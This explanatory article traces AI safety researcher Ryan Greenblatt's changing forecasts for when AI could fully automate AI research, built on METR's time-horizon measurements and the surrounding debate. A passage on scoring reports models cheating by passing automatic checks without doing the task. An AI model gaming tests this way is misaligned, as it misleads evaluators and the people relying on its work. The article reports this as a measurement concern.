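# Ryan Greenblatt's AGI timeline forecasts: longer in August 2025, shorter in 2026

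## What Greenblatt forecasts and how AI progress is measured

Ryan Greenblatt is an AI safety researcher who publishes forecasts of when AI could take over the work of AI research. He made these forecasts as chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Since autumn 2026 he has worked at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), whose measurements the forecasts rely on most. In August 2025 he lowered his probability that AI could take over AI research by the end of 2028 from about 25% to about 15%. In spring 2026 he raised it to a bit under 30%.

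### The milestone and its neighbours

Greenblatt's main forecast is for full automation of AI R&D, the point at which AI can do essentially all the work of AI research and development, from having the ideas and writing the code to running the experiments and deciding what to try next. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he defines "essentially all" to mean that progress would slow by only about 5% if a company fired every human doing this work. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) sets no such threshold and gives only his estimate of the chance of AI "capable of" full automation. The forecast is therefore about what AI could do, so a company that had such a system but kept its researchers would still count.

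The title of the 2025 post mentions AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can), but its probabilities are all for automating AI R&D. This is partly because AGI has no agreed threshold, but mainly because of a possible feedback loop in which AIs do research that produces smarter AIs, which then do better research. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt gave a median guess of four or five years' worth of AI progress in a single year once the loop starts. He also said he would expect AI that beats humans at every job probably within a year of full automation. If that's right, the date of full AI R&D automation matters most, since most other milestones would follow soon after. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, had long doubted the loop, expecting limits on computing power and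 on data from human experts to hold it back.

AI may also automate AI R&D earlier than most other work, because AI companies try hard to make their models good at it and many of its results are easy to check. A forecast for AGI in general would obscure this difference in timing.

A related milestone is full automation of research engineering, the coding and experiment-running part of AI R&D, as distinct from choosing ideas and directions. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* likewise separates implementing experiments from ideation and prioritization. Full automation of research engineering can't come later than full automation of AI R&D, since research engineering is part of AI R&D. In August 2025, Greenblatt guessed that the gap between the two would be roughly 3 months to 1.5 years.

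The term Automated Coder comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) briefly defines it as "full automation of coding". The working test is whether an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

AI R&D parity, an idea Greenblatt took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, applies a similar test to everyone who does AI R&D. A leading AI company has reached parity when it would lose less by firing all those people than by going back to 2020-era AI. Parity is weaker than full automation because firing them could still hurt the company badly. How much weaker is a matter of judgement, but in 2026 Greenblatt gave the two similar probabilities of arriving by the end of 2028, 30% for parity and perhaps 26% for full automation.

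Greenblatt's order from easiest to hardest is Automated Coder, parity, and full automation. He gave Automated Coder a higher probability than parity in every year, which puzzled one reader of the 2026 post, but Automated Coder covers only software engineering, while parity also covers research. Full automation of research engineering is harder to rank relative to parity, because a company could reach parity with people still doing some of the engineering.

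### How METR measures a time horizon

None of these milestones has happened, so there is no trend in them to extrapolate. Greenblatt extrapolates the time horizon instead: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate. The measure comes from METR, where Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. (Greenblatt reviewed a draft and gave input on the scoring.)

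The researchers began with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, for example picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. One that takes just under an hour might be to write a script that converts data from one format to another, using examples to work out the rules. The last seven are machine learning engineering problems that take eight hours each.

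METR then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. It defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated one. On the eight-hour problems, everyone had eight hours, and the average score of the human attempts became the pass mark.

Next came the AI models. Each ran inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and keeps it working in a loop, and each made about eight attempts at every task. METR reduced every attempt to success or failure and fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

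$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task time at which the same curve reaches 0.8. With natural logarithms, that time is $t = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on $\beta$, the steepness of the curve.

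The curves are rather flat. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Those two points determine the curve, which implies about a 67% chance of success on a one-hour task and about 26% on an eight-hour one.

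Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer because human time is only a rough guide to what an AI finds hard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks short enough that it consistently fails at few of them. Greenblatt similarly argued in 2026 that "reliability" is a slightly misleading name for the success rate, since most of the variation is between tasks and little of it comes from a model randomly failing at something it can usually do.

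A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

### The doubling times

The measure became popular with forecasters because of its trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon at 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

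In August 2025 Greenblatt read the data as showing a doubling time of about 210 days historically, about 185 days in 2024, and about 135 days in 2025 up to that point. Over a full year, those rates multiply the horizon by roughly 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5, so small differences in doubling time greatly change a four-year extrapolation.

The 2025 figure is the least reliable. It covers about seven months and counts o3 as a 2025 model based on its public release, although OpenAI announced it in December 2024. Greenblatt thought the data fit a one-time jump from o3 followed by a rate closer to the historical one. Kwa and colleagues had similarly low confidence in a trend based on 2024 and 2025 alone, which used seven models.

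The growth rate over the whole period is more certain than any single model's time horizon. METR reported a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together and the doubling time barely changes.

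### What the task suite can't measure

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. A program scores each one, no other people or AIs are involved, little changes unless the AI changes it, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. When Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors, models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But performance on the messier half had been improving at a similar rate to performance on the cleaner half. This gives some support to forecasts that extrapolate the trend, but much less to estimates of how long a real-world task AIs can currently complete.

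The human times also depend on how well people know the code. When METR tested a handful of real issues from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times, so a two-hour horizon is best read as two hours of work for a capable newcomer. An experienced employee might need a small fraction of that. The times are also biased in the other direction, because METR counted only successful human attempts. More than half of the attempts at the longest tasks failed, so the official lengths of those tasks are probably too short.

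The suite's ceiling matters most for Greenblatt's forecasts. In July 2025, in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?*, he worried that the suite was getting old and would become noisier and less meaningful at longer horizons, and he suggested looking at the 80% figure if that happened. In August he wrote that the suite might fail to measure horizons beyond around 8 hours. When he forecasts a horizon of weeks or a month, he is imagining the suite extended with longer and harder tasks of roughly the same kind.

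METR found a similar limit in its own checks. In November 2025 it calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best real model had on that task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed some tasks that looked broken. METR has since enlarged the suite, and it now warns on its public page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

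Scoring also gets harder near the top. Models sometimes cheat by passing the automatic check without doing the task, and METR marks clear cases as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored.

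### Why 2025 might have been very fast

At the start of 2025 Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance of AI capable of full automation of AI R&D by the start of 2029, then four years away, and about 50% by the start of 2033. Some of the weight on the early date came from a specific story about the year ahead, which he set out in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?*

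The story was mostly about reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and the successful attempts are reinforced. Companies were still using little of the computing power they could put into it, so they could scale it up quickly. This would help if they could train models directly on useful work, or if skill at something more arbitrary, like competition programming, transferred to useful work. He also thought OpenAI might have concentrated on problems a model answers in one go, and not yet tried hard to apply reinforcement learning to agentic software engineering, where the model works through many steps with tools. If so, the first company to make a serious attempt could see a jump.

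The other strand was pretraining, the earlier and larger stage in which a model learns by predicting text. Larger pretraining runs had so far disappointed, but perhaps for somewhat random reasons, such as problems with individual runs. If so, some might succeed in 2025.

He made these predictions tentatively, describing the arguments as reasonably compelling and deserving "a decent amount of weight". By July, with GPT-5 at most a few weeks away, his median estimate for its 50% horizon was only 2.75 hours. He started with o3's 1.5 hours, allowed one doubling for the four months since its release, and lowered the result slightly. A horizon above 6 hours would have meant the faster scenario was right.

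In August he listed what models might have achieved by then if progress in 2025 had been very fast. They would have had a 50% horizon of 8 hours on METR's suite, which is 1.8 doublings beyond what METR measured for GPT-5, or about eight months ahead even at the quick 2025 rate. They would also have mostly saturated SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and requests from open-source projects with tests to check each fix, without using extra computing power when answering. And they would have scored perhaps 75 to 80% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks.

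## Why the models of 2025 lengthened his timelines

On 20 August 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt published new probabilities in a Redwood Research post for AI that can fully automate AI R&D. He gave about 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033, down from 25% and 50% in January. He didn't state a new median, but it must be somewhat later than the old one, which was the start of 2033.

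Greenblatt's forecast changed most for the next few years. He wrote that timelines under three years now looked roughly half as likely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #131 Part 2*, thought some update was warranted and interpreted Greenblatt's chances for 2033 as not much changed.

### How a fast year could lengthen a forecast

Greenblatt thought progress in 2025 was faster than usual, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August also suggested that AI might have advanced faster than the long-term trend. So it seems a little odd at first that he became less optimistic about the speed of progress.

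The explanation is that he had started the year giving real weight to something much faster still, and part of his 25% depended on it. Here is an illustration with made-up numbers, which is not Greenblatt's own model. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a very fast year. If the year is very fast, automation by 2029 has a 50% chance, and otherwise it has a 14% chance. The overall probability is then

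$$0.30 \times 0.50 + 0.70 \times 0.14 \approx 0.25$$

By August it was clear that the very fast year wasn't happening, so only the 14% was left. Progress hadn't slowed down. Someone who had never expected a very fast year would have started at 14% and could reasonably have stayed there, or even gone up a bit after seeing above-trend progress.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Greenblatt said he had been "too bullish ex-ante", meaning that part of his January optimism had been a mistake even given what he knew then. He still recommended putting some probability on each promising advance breaking the trend.

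Some other evidence also pointed towards slower progress. If o3 caused a one-time bump, the 135-day figure exaggerates the underlying rate. Companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and done several serious training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, without a very large jump in what the models could do. Pretraining looked particularly weak. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (May 2025), Greenblatt had noted that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, the models with the largest known pretraining runs, didn't seem much better than models trained with far less computing power, though he allowed that OpenAI probably hadn't applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively. He also understood that OpenAI probably hadn't built GPT-5 on a substantially better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning.

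Most of the progress would then have to come from reinforcement learning. Greenblatt estimated in May that companies could scale it up to around 30 times the amount used for o3, but he didn't know whether the returns would continue. In August he thought they might diminish if the underlying pretrained model stayed the same.

A year of on-trend or slightly above-trend progress is also a reason to raise the probability for 2033, because it is evidence against the view that AI was about to level off shortly after GPT-4 and so makes a long extrapolation more trustworthy. Greenblatt found this argument reasonable but thought the lack of a fast year outweighed it. His numbers show something like this effect. If AI R&D had not been automated by the start of 2029, his January forecast implied a 33% chance that it would be within the next four years (25 points out of the remaining 75). His August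 forecast implied a 35% chance (30 out of 85). So the whole decline for 2033 comes from the lower chance of automation before 2029.

### Extrapolating to a one-month horizon

For the next two years or so, Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days, a little faster than in 2024 and slower than in 2025. The time needed to reach any target horizon is then

$$\text{days} = 170 \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

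GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Two working weeks, or 80 hours, is 35 times longer, which is 5.1 doublings. At 170 days per doubling, that would take 872 days, until the last week of December 2027. Greenblatt's own estimate was around the start of 2028.

He used a harder target, a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, for the point where automation might start to speed up AI R&D substantially. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only about 25 minutes. A working month of about 167 hours is 400 times that, or 8.6 doublings. Those take almost exactly four years, which again agrees with his figure. Requiring 80% reliability rather than 50% accounts for about 2.5 of those doublings, or more than a year of the wait.

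The table shows how much these dates depend on the doubling time, counting from GPT-5's release.

| Target horizon | GPT-5's horizon | Doublings needed | At 135 days (2025 rate) | At 170 days (Greenblatt's forecast) | At 210 days (historical rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, 50% | 2 h 17 min | 5.1 | July 2027 | December 2027 | July 2028 |
| One month, 80% | 25 min | 8.6 | October 2028 | August 2029 | July 2030 |

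An error in GPT-5's measured horizon would matter less than the choice between the 2025 rate and the historical rate, which moves the one-month date by 21 months. If the true horizon were double or half the measured one, each date in the middle column would move by one doubling time, a bit under six months.

Greenblatt wasn't very confident in a four-year extrapolation, because progress could turn out slower or faster than the trend. It could be slower because growth in training compute will probably slow near the end of the period. In May he had guessed that AI chips already took up about 15% of chip-making capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before companies need many more factories. But he expected a lag of perhaps two or three years before slower compute growth led to slower AI progress, so the slowdown should affect the 2033 forecast more than the 2029 one. Progress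 could also be faster than the trend, because horizons might start to grow superexponentially as AIs became more general.

### From a month-long task to full automation

Greenblatt gave roughly a 25% chance, with a question mark, that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That would require 8.6 doublings in the 864 days left when he wrote, or one about every 100 days, close to the 96 days he gives. Both figures are well below even the 135-day doubling time of 2025 and less than half the historical doubling time.

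An AI with that horizon still couldn't do all of AI research. Greenblatt's median estimate for the time from the one-month horizon to full automation of research engineering was about two years. This estimate already allows for AI speeding up the research and for some superexponential growth. He estimated that the further step to full automation of AI R&D would take another 3 to 18 months.

Adding these estimates to the trend date of August 2029 puts full automation between late 2031 and early 2033. Medians don't strictly add up like this, but the result is roughly consistent with the 45% chance he gives full automation by the start of 2033.

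The estimates also depend on each other. If AI reached the one-month horizon unusually early, Greenblatt expected the remaining steps to go faster too. But AI might reach it early because research engineering is surprisingly easy to automate, in which case more of the difficulty would remain in the rest of AI R&D.

Greenblatt's 15% chance of full automation by the start of 2029 can be split into cases where AI reaches the one-month horizon by the start of 2028 and cases where it doesn't. If $q$ is the chance of full automation during 2028 in the first group, that group contributes $0.25q$ to the total. Greenblatt thought it unlikely that AI would get the rest of the way in time, so $q$ is below one half and the first group contributes less than 12.5 percentage points. If $q$ were a third, it would contribute about 8 points, and the other 7 would have to come from the second group. Given the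 size of the remaining gaps, most cases in the second group would need progress much faster than the trend.

Greenblatt thought full automation before 2028 would probably involve a reasonably large break in the trend, not just steady progress with known methods. In September he estimated that there had been perhaps two massive breakthroughs in about 20 years, first deep learning at scale and then, less certainly, generative pretraining. He didn't count reasoning models. If such breakthroughs arrive at random, an average of one every ten years would mean about a 29% chance of at least one between August 2025 and the start of 2029. He was also open to a rate of one every 7 years or one every 20, which would give 38% or 15%.

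A breakthrough wouldn't guarantee automation, since companies would still need time to scale it up. If one in four breakthroughs led to full automation by 2029, that would add about 7 percentage points. This double counts some cases, because a breakthrough could also be how AI reaches the one-month horizon early. Still, 15% seems sensible given his other views, even though the trend alone points to the early 2030s.

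### The disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, talked with Greenblatt about timelines around the time of the post and was also lengthening his own. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and 2028 in February. In August he said he "directionally" agreed with Greenblatt and gave a median of around the end of 2029.

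Their biggest disagreement was about superexponential growth. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* gives two common arguments for expecting it even if AI doesn't automate much of its own research. One is that a superintelligence would have an infinite time horizon on some definitions, and exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time. The other is that doubling a task's length adds less difficulty when the task is already long, so later doublings of the time horizon should be easier.

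Greenblatt accepted that this would matter a lot eventually, but doubted it would make a huge difference before the one-month horizon. Plain exponential growth still fitted the data well after a decent number of doublings. He also thought people become fully general at tasks of around a few months, since a project of several months takes the same skills as one of several years, but being able to do a week's work isn't enough for either. He expected AIs to reach this point at longer tasks than people do.

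Greenblatt put a 10 to 15% chance on superexponential growth halving the average doubling time, from 170 days to 85, before AI reached the one-month horizon. He reported Kokotajlo's figure as more like 35%. At 85 days per doubling, AI would reach that horizon in August 2027. So Kokotajlo's probability for this route alone was higher than the 25% Greenblatt gave to AI reaching the horizon by any route before the start of 2028.

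Past data can do little to settle this. When METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, the researcher Jacob Hilton went further and called it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to these measurements. But Kokotajlo's case was mainly about horizons that no model had reached yet. METR (2026) thought there was a good argument that growth would eventually become superexponential, but little data on how strongly. It noted that the AI Futures Project's newer model is highly sensitive to that strength. By 2026 Greenblatt thought such growth was well under way, as he wrote for Redwood Research.

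The two also disagreed about how long it would take to get from month-long benchmark tasks to full automation of research engineering. Greenblatt listed his own estimate, a median of about two years, as a major difference between them. It matters about as much as the growth rate. Even with 85-day doublings, waiting two years from August 2027 puts the automation of research engineering in August 2029, already too late for his first deadline. (He would expect a shorter wait in that case, but it would have to be a lot shorter.)

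### What readers objected to

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be small and cheap, to compete on price, or to avoid alarming the public, in which case it would be weak evidence of how good a model OpenAI could make. Greenblatt replied in the comments on Redwood Research's blog that the update mostly wasn't about GPT-5, and that its release had only prompted him to write up his views on the year. He conceded that a title making this clear would have been more accurate. His evidence supports his reply, since it included several companies' training runs.

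Other readers worried about the benchmarks. One commenter on the Redwood Research post called METR's time horizons the best data available for extrapolation, but still only one data set. Another argued that SWE-bench and METR's tasks cover a small part of real software engineering, and that forecasting from them invites Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. METR's own results partly support this. When it ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks, the code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. But METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different absolute levels. Greenblatt's forecast partly allows for the problem, because he expected about two more years of work after AI could do month-long benchmark tasks. If benchmarks are even more misleading than he thought, his timelines should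 be longer.

A different objection would shorten the timelines. One reader pointed out that people do long projects as a series of small tasks, each taking less than a day, including the task of working out what to do next. A team of AI agents that was good enough at short tasks might therefore suddenly become capable of much longer ones. Someone replied that being able to do every part of a project doesn't mean knowing what the parts are. The response was that managers break projects into parts all the time, and that this is also a fairly short task.

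METR's definition excludes the work that is easiest to divide. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only makes sense in light of the earlier ones. If AIs got good at dividing up work like this, their measured horizons would rise sharply, so the objection is another argument for superexponential growth. One commenter agreed that each doubling should be easier in some sense, but noted that training gets harder as tasks get longer. An AI learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months to finish one attempt, which would make a two-month doubling time hard to sustain. The commenter didn't say which effect was stronger.

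Greenblatt may also have overestimated how capable AI must be to speed up research. A reader suggested that a horizon of a month or less at 80% reliability could be enough for a huge acceleration, if companies found good ways to run many small experiments in parallel or to combine AI and human work. In September Greenblatt guessed that even a one-month horizon at 50% reliability, which the trend reaches in about three years, would make AI R&D substantially more productive. He still thought full automation in under three years was pretty unlikely if progress stayed on trend.

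The September post was mainly a reply to people who thought the very fast progress was still coming, only late. They argued that companies had so far used poor reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and automatic graders that models train on) and that good ones would produce the jump. Greenblatt answered that companies had been improving their environments all along, and that the trend already included those improvements. In his view, steady growth in AI comes from many advances that each look like a huge deal to the people working on them. He responded similarly to the claim that companies were botching their training runs and would soon get them right. Even a fix worth four times as much computing power would add only about half a year of progress, he argued, and companies that keep moving to larger scales will keep making new mistakes.

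## Why he shortened his timelines in early 2026

Greenblatt published his next full forecast, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), on 6 April 2026, though he had mostly changed his mind in February. He put the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at perhaps 26%, up from about 15% in August 2025.

His 30% for AI R&D parity by the same date isn't comparable with the 15% he gave in August, because parity is a weaker milestone than the one he was forecasting then. His probability for the August milestone rose by about three quarters, rather than doubling as a comparison of the two figures would suggest.

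### The new medians

His median for parity was early 2031. The post has no median for full automation, but that median must be later, so comparing early 2031 with his August forecast of 2033 or later overstates how much he shortened his timelines.

He also gave a median of late 2034 for what he calls "AI stack + conflict parity". This applies the parity test to everything involved in maintaining and improving the AI supply chain and in winning wars, including mining, construction and fully autonomous manufacturing. His median was similar for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TEDAI), the AI Futures Project's term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When a reader of the Redwood Research post on LessWrong asked why the two medians were so close, Greenblatt answered that TEDAI requires more capable AI while the parity milestone requires a lot of robots, and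 either could come first. If AI progress is fast, TEDAI probably arrives before the robots, and if it's slow, there is time to build the robots first.

Greenblatt's median dates for parity and TEDAI are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years. Both delays have long right tails, so the median of their total is more than the sum of their medians. For example, suppose the wait for parity and the wait from parity to TEDAI are independent and exponentially distributed, each with a median of 2 years. The median total wait is then about 4.8 years, which puts the median dates 2.8 years apart even though the median gap is 2 years. Greenblatt's 1.75-year estimate is also conditional on parity arriving before 2035, which excludes the slowest scenarios, where he would expect the next step to be slow too.

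He warned that his numbers weren't very stable and that he had moved moderately towards longer timelines in the previous week. The numbers also mostly leave out the possibility of aggressive government action to slow AI down.

### Faster models and a stretched measurement

Two models from late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, performed well above Greenblatt's expectations. He gave this little weight at first, since some models will always be larger jumps than others. Then Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, beat his raised expectations too. He now estimated that METR's 50% horizon had doubled about every 107 days (3.5 months) over 2025, compared with the 170 days he had forecast in August.

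Some of the apparent speed-up came from a change in the tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from a bit over two hours to 3 hours 34 minutes, and lowered the estimated doubling time since the start of 2024 from 109 days to 89. At Greenblatt's rate of 170 days per doubling, the new GPT-5 figure alone would bring forward the date at which models reach any given 50% time horizon by about three and a half months.

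METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for Opus 4.5, which was only two and a half months older. Greenblatt called this a big jump but considered the measurement unreliable, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) supports his caution. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counterintuitively, the estimate would also have dropped, to 9 hours, if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole fitted curve. A METR employee, commenting under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, said the model's real horizon was beyond what the task suite could accurately measure.

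But the raw results were still impressive. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. A month later, she guessed it would be over 100 hours.

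Greenblatt also came to expect AI progress to be a decent amount faster in 2026 than in 2025, with large returns from a substantial increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining. He had previously expected it to be a bit slower, partly because reinforcement learning had used up some easy gains.

### Tasks an AI can check for itself

The larger surprise was on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no new ideas, which Greenblatt calls ESNI tasks. An example is writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program. The AI can write tests, run its code against them, fix what fails and repeat until the budget runs out. It will still make bad decisions, but most show up as failed tests and so do little lasting damage. Several AIs can write tests separately, in case one gets them wrong.

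Greenblatt thought he had underrated how much it helps when a task is easy to check. Companies can train models on such tasks more easily, and the trained model can then check its own work on the job. If a company can grade a task but the AI can't easily check it, only the training benefit remains. He thought performance fell more from the first kind of task to the second than from the second to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

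Self-correction is also why he thought horizons on ESNI tasks were already growing superexponentially. As a toy example (not Greenblatt's), suppose an AI makes one serious mistake per ten hours of human work. If it catches 90% of its mistakes, one goes uncorrected every 100 hours. At 95% this becomes every 200 hours, and at 97.5% every 400. Each doubling requires half as many percentage points of improvement as the one before, and an AI that caught every mistake would have no limit on its horizon.

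One reader pointed out that the toy example can't be a complete explanation. If failures were spread evenly through a task like this, the 50% horizon would be only about 6.6 times the 90% horizon ($\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.9$). Greenblatt predicted a far bigger ratio by the end of 2026, with a 50% horizon on ESNI tasks of years to decades and a 90% horizon of more like hours or days. The reader suggested that some tasks contain a part that needs taste or a new idea, and that the AI fails those tasks however long it works. Greenblatt agreed that this was roughly his view. So even with a 50% horizon of several years, a company couldn't expect the AI to finish any given ESNI project.

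### What he tried himself

Greenblatt had written a program that coordinates many AI agents, and he used it to test how far current models could get on their own. He chose two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. The AIs completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On one project, they beat or nearly beat a large closed-source product in some respects, though with bugs and missing features. On the other, he expected the result to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The code quality was low in both.

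Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for the AIs on goals, metrics and infrastructure. Later he had to restate priorities and prompt them to continue when they stopped too early.

The AIs did much worse on a hard AI R&D task. It was also easy and cheap to verify, but it involved improving something people had already optimized heavily. The AIs made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a bit over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and at choosing between them, and spent most of their time making small tweaks or waiting for runs to finish.

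These were informal trials by one researcher, who didn't disclose the tasks and estimated the human time himself, so nobody else can check the figures. Some of the public evidence is also disputed. Greenblatt cited a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself, which he thought would have taken a person roughly a year. A commenter objected that the compiler was over 100,000 times slower than a real one and estimated the work at more than a month. Greenblatt replied that nobody had claimed it was an optimizing compiler.

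Better evidence came four days after his post, when Rein (2026) announced preliminary results from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that METR had developed with the research group Epoch AI. Models have to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, and their version must give exactly the same output, including on tests they never see. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. In Epoch AI's later full release of *MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 did the same job in 14 hours for $251, failing one test out of 2,001. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen them in training. However, they rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed on some that did.

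### Four times or twenty

Greenblatt named one clear error in his earlier forecasts. He had expected the 50% horizon on ESNI tasks to be about 4 times the horizon on METR's suite. By spring 2026, he thought the ratio was around 20 and considered well over 100 plausible.

If the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is right, multiplying it by 4 gives a bit more than a working week, and multiplying it by 20 gives six working weeks. In March 2026, Greenblatt's range for ESNI tasks was a month to several years. The upper end would require a factor of several hundred, so a factor of 20 is close to the cautious end of his estimates.

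One reader raised a version of the August objection that long projects can be split into small tasks. The reader argued that a huge team of people who each stayed for only a few days could probably finish many of these projects, with similarly sloppy code, so by that measure the AIs' real horizon might be a few days or a week. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but thought an AI able to match a team whose members each stay for a week could already speed up AI R&D a lot. The reader's timelines weren't very different from his.

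### How much of AI research looks like this

Greenblatt noted in the Redwood Research post that little current AI R&D is ESNI work. Building well-specified internal tools qualifies, and so does writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise description. But most machine learning research at AI companies either needs expensive experiments or takes judgement to choose the idea, set up the test and interpret the result. He thought horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. If so, AIs that can do six weeks of ESNI work can do only about half a day of typical work at the companies that matter most for his forecast.

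He thought the models had quite bad taste and judgement in many areas, and that these were improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. One possible reason is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, where progress is perhaps two to three times slower than in AI overall. At the current rate, AIs seemed at least several years away from using expensive experiments as efficiently as the top human experts. He had also watched AIs do a lot of stupid things while he tried to automate safety research.

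He shortened his timelines anyway, mainly because he hadn't expected AIs to be able to do such large tasks by now. He had been waiting to see whether superexponential growth was real, and he now saw it in one fairly representative area, somewhat earlier than his median. He also thought that a lot of AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up a good deal, and that moderately better AIs might resemble such engineers.

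One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, arguing that language models succeed through a great many shallow tricks. Success on hard tasks used to look like proof of something deeper, but models now do very hard tasks while still lacking judgement, so the commenter considered difficulty a poor guide to how close they are to doing research. The AI R&D trial fits this reading fairly well, since it was as checkable as the software projects and the AIs still got stuck for lack of ideas. Greenblatt's forecast partly allows for this, because even after the update he thought full automation by the end of 2028 was unlikely.

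### Other forecasters moved the same way

Cotra had slightly shorter timelines than Greenblatt. Her median for parity in AI research was early 2030, about a year before his. Her median was mid 2032 for parity in AI production, which is like his supply-chain milestone without the war-fighting. In her Planned Obsolescence post on the milestones, she explained that her older definition of "full automation" allowed progress to slow by up to 25% without the humans, making it easier to reach than Greenblatt's, which allows about 5%.

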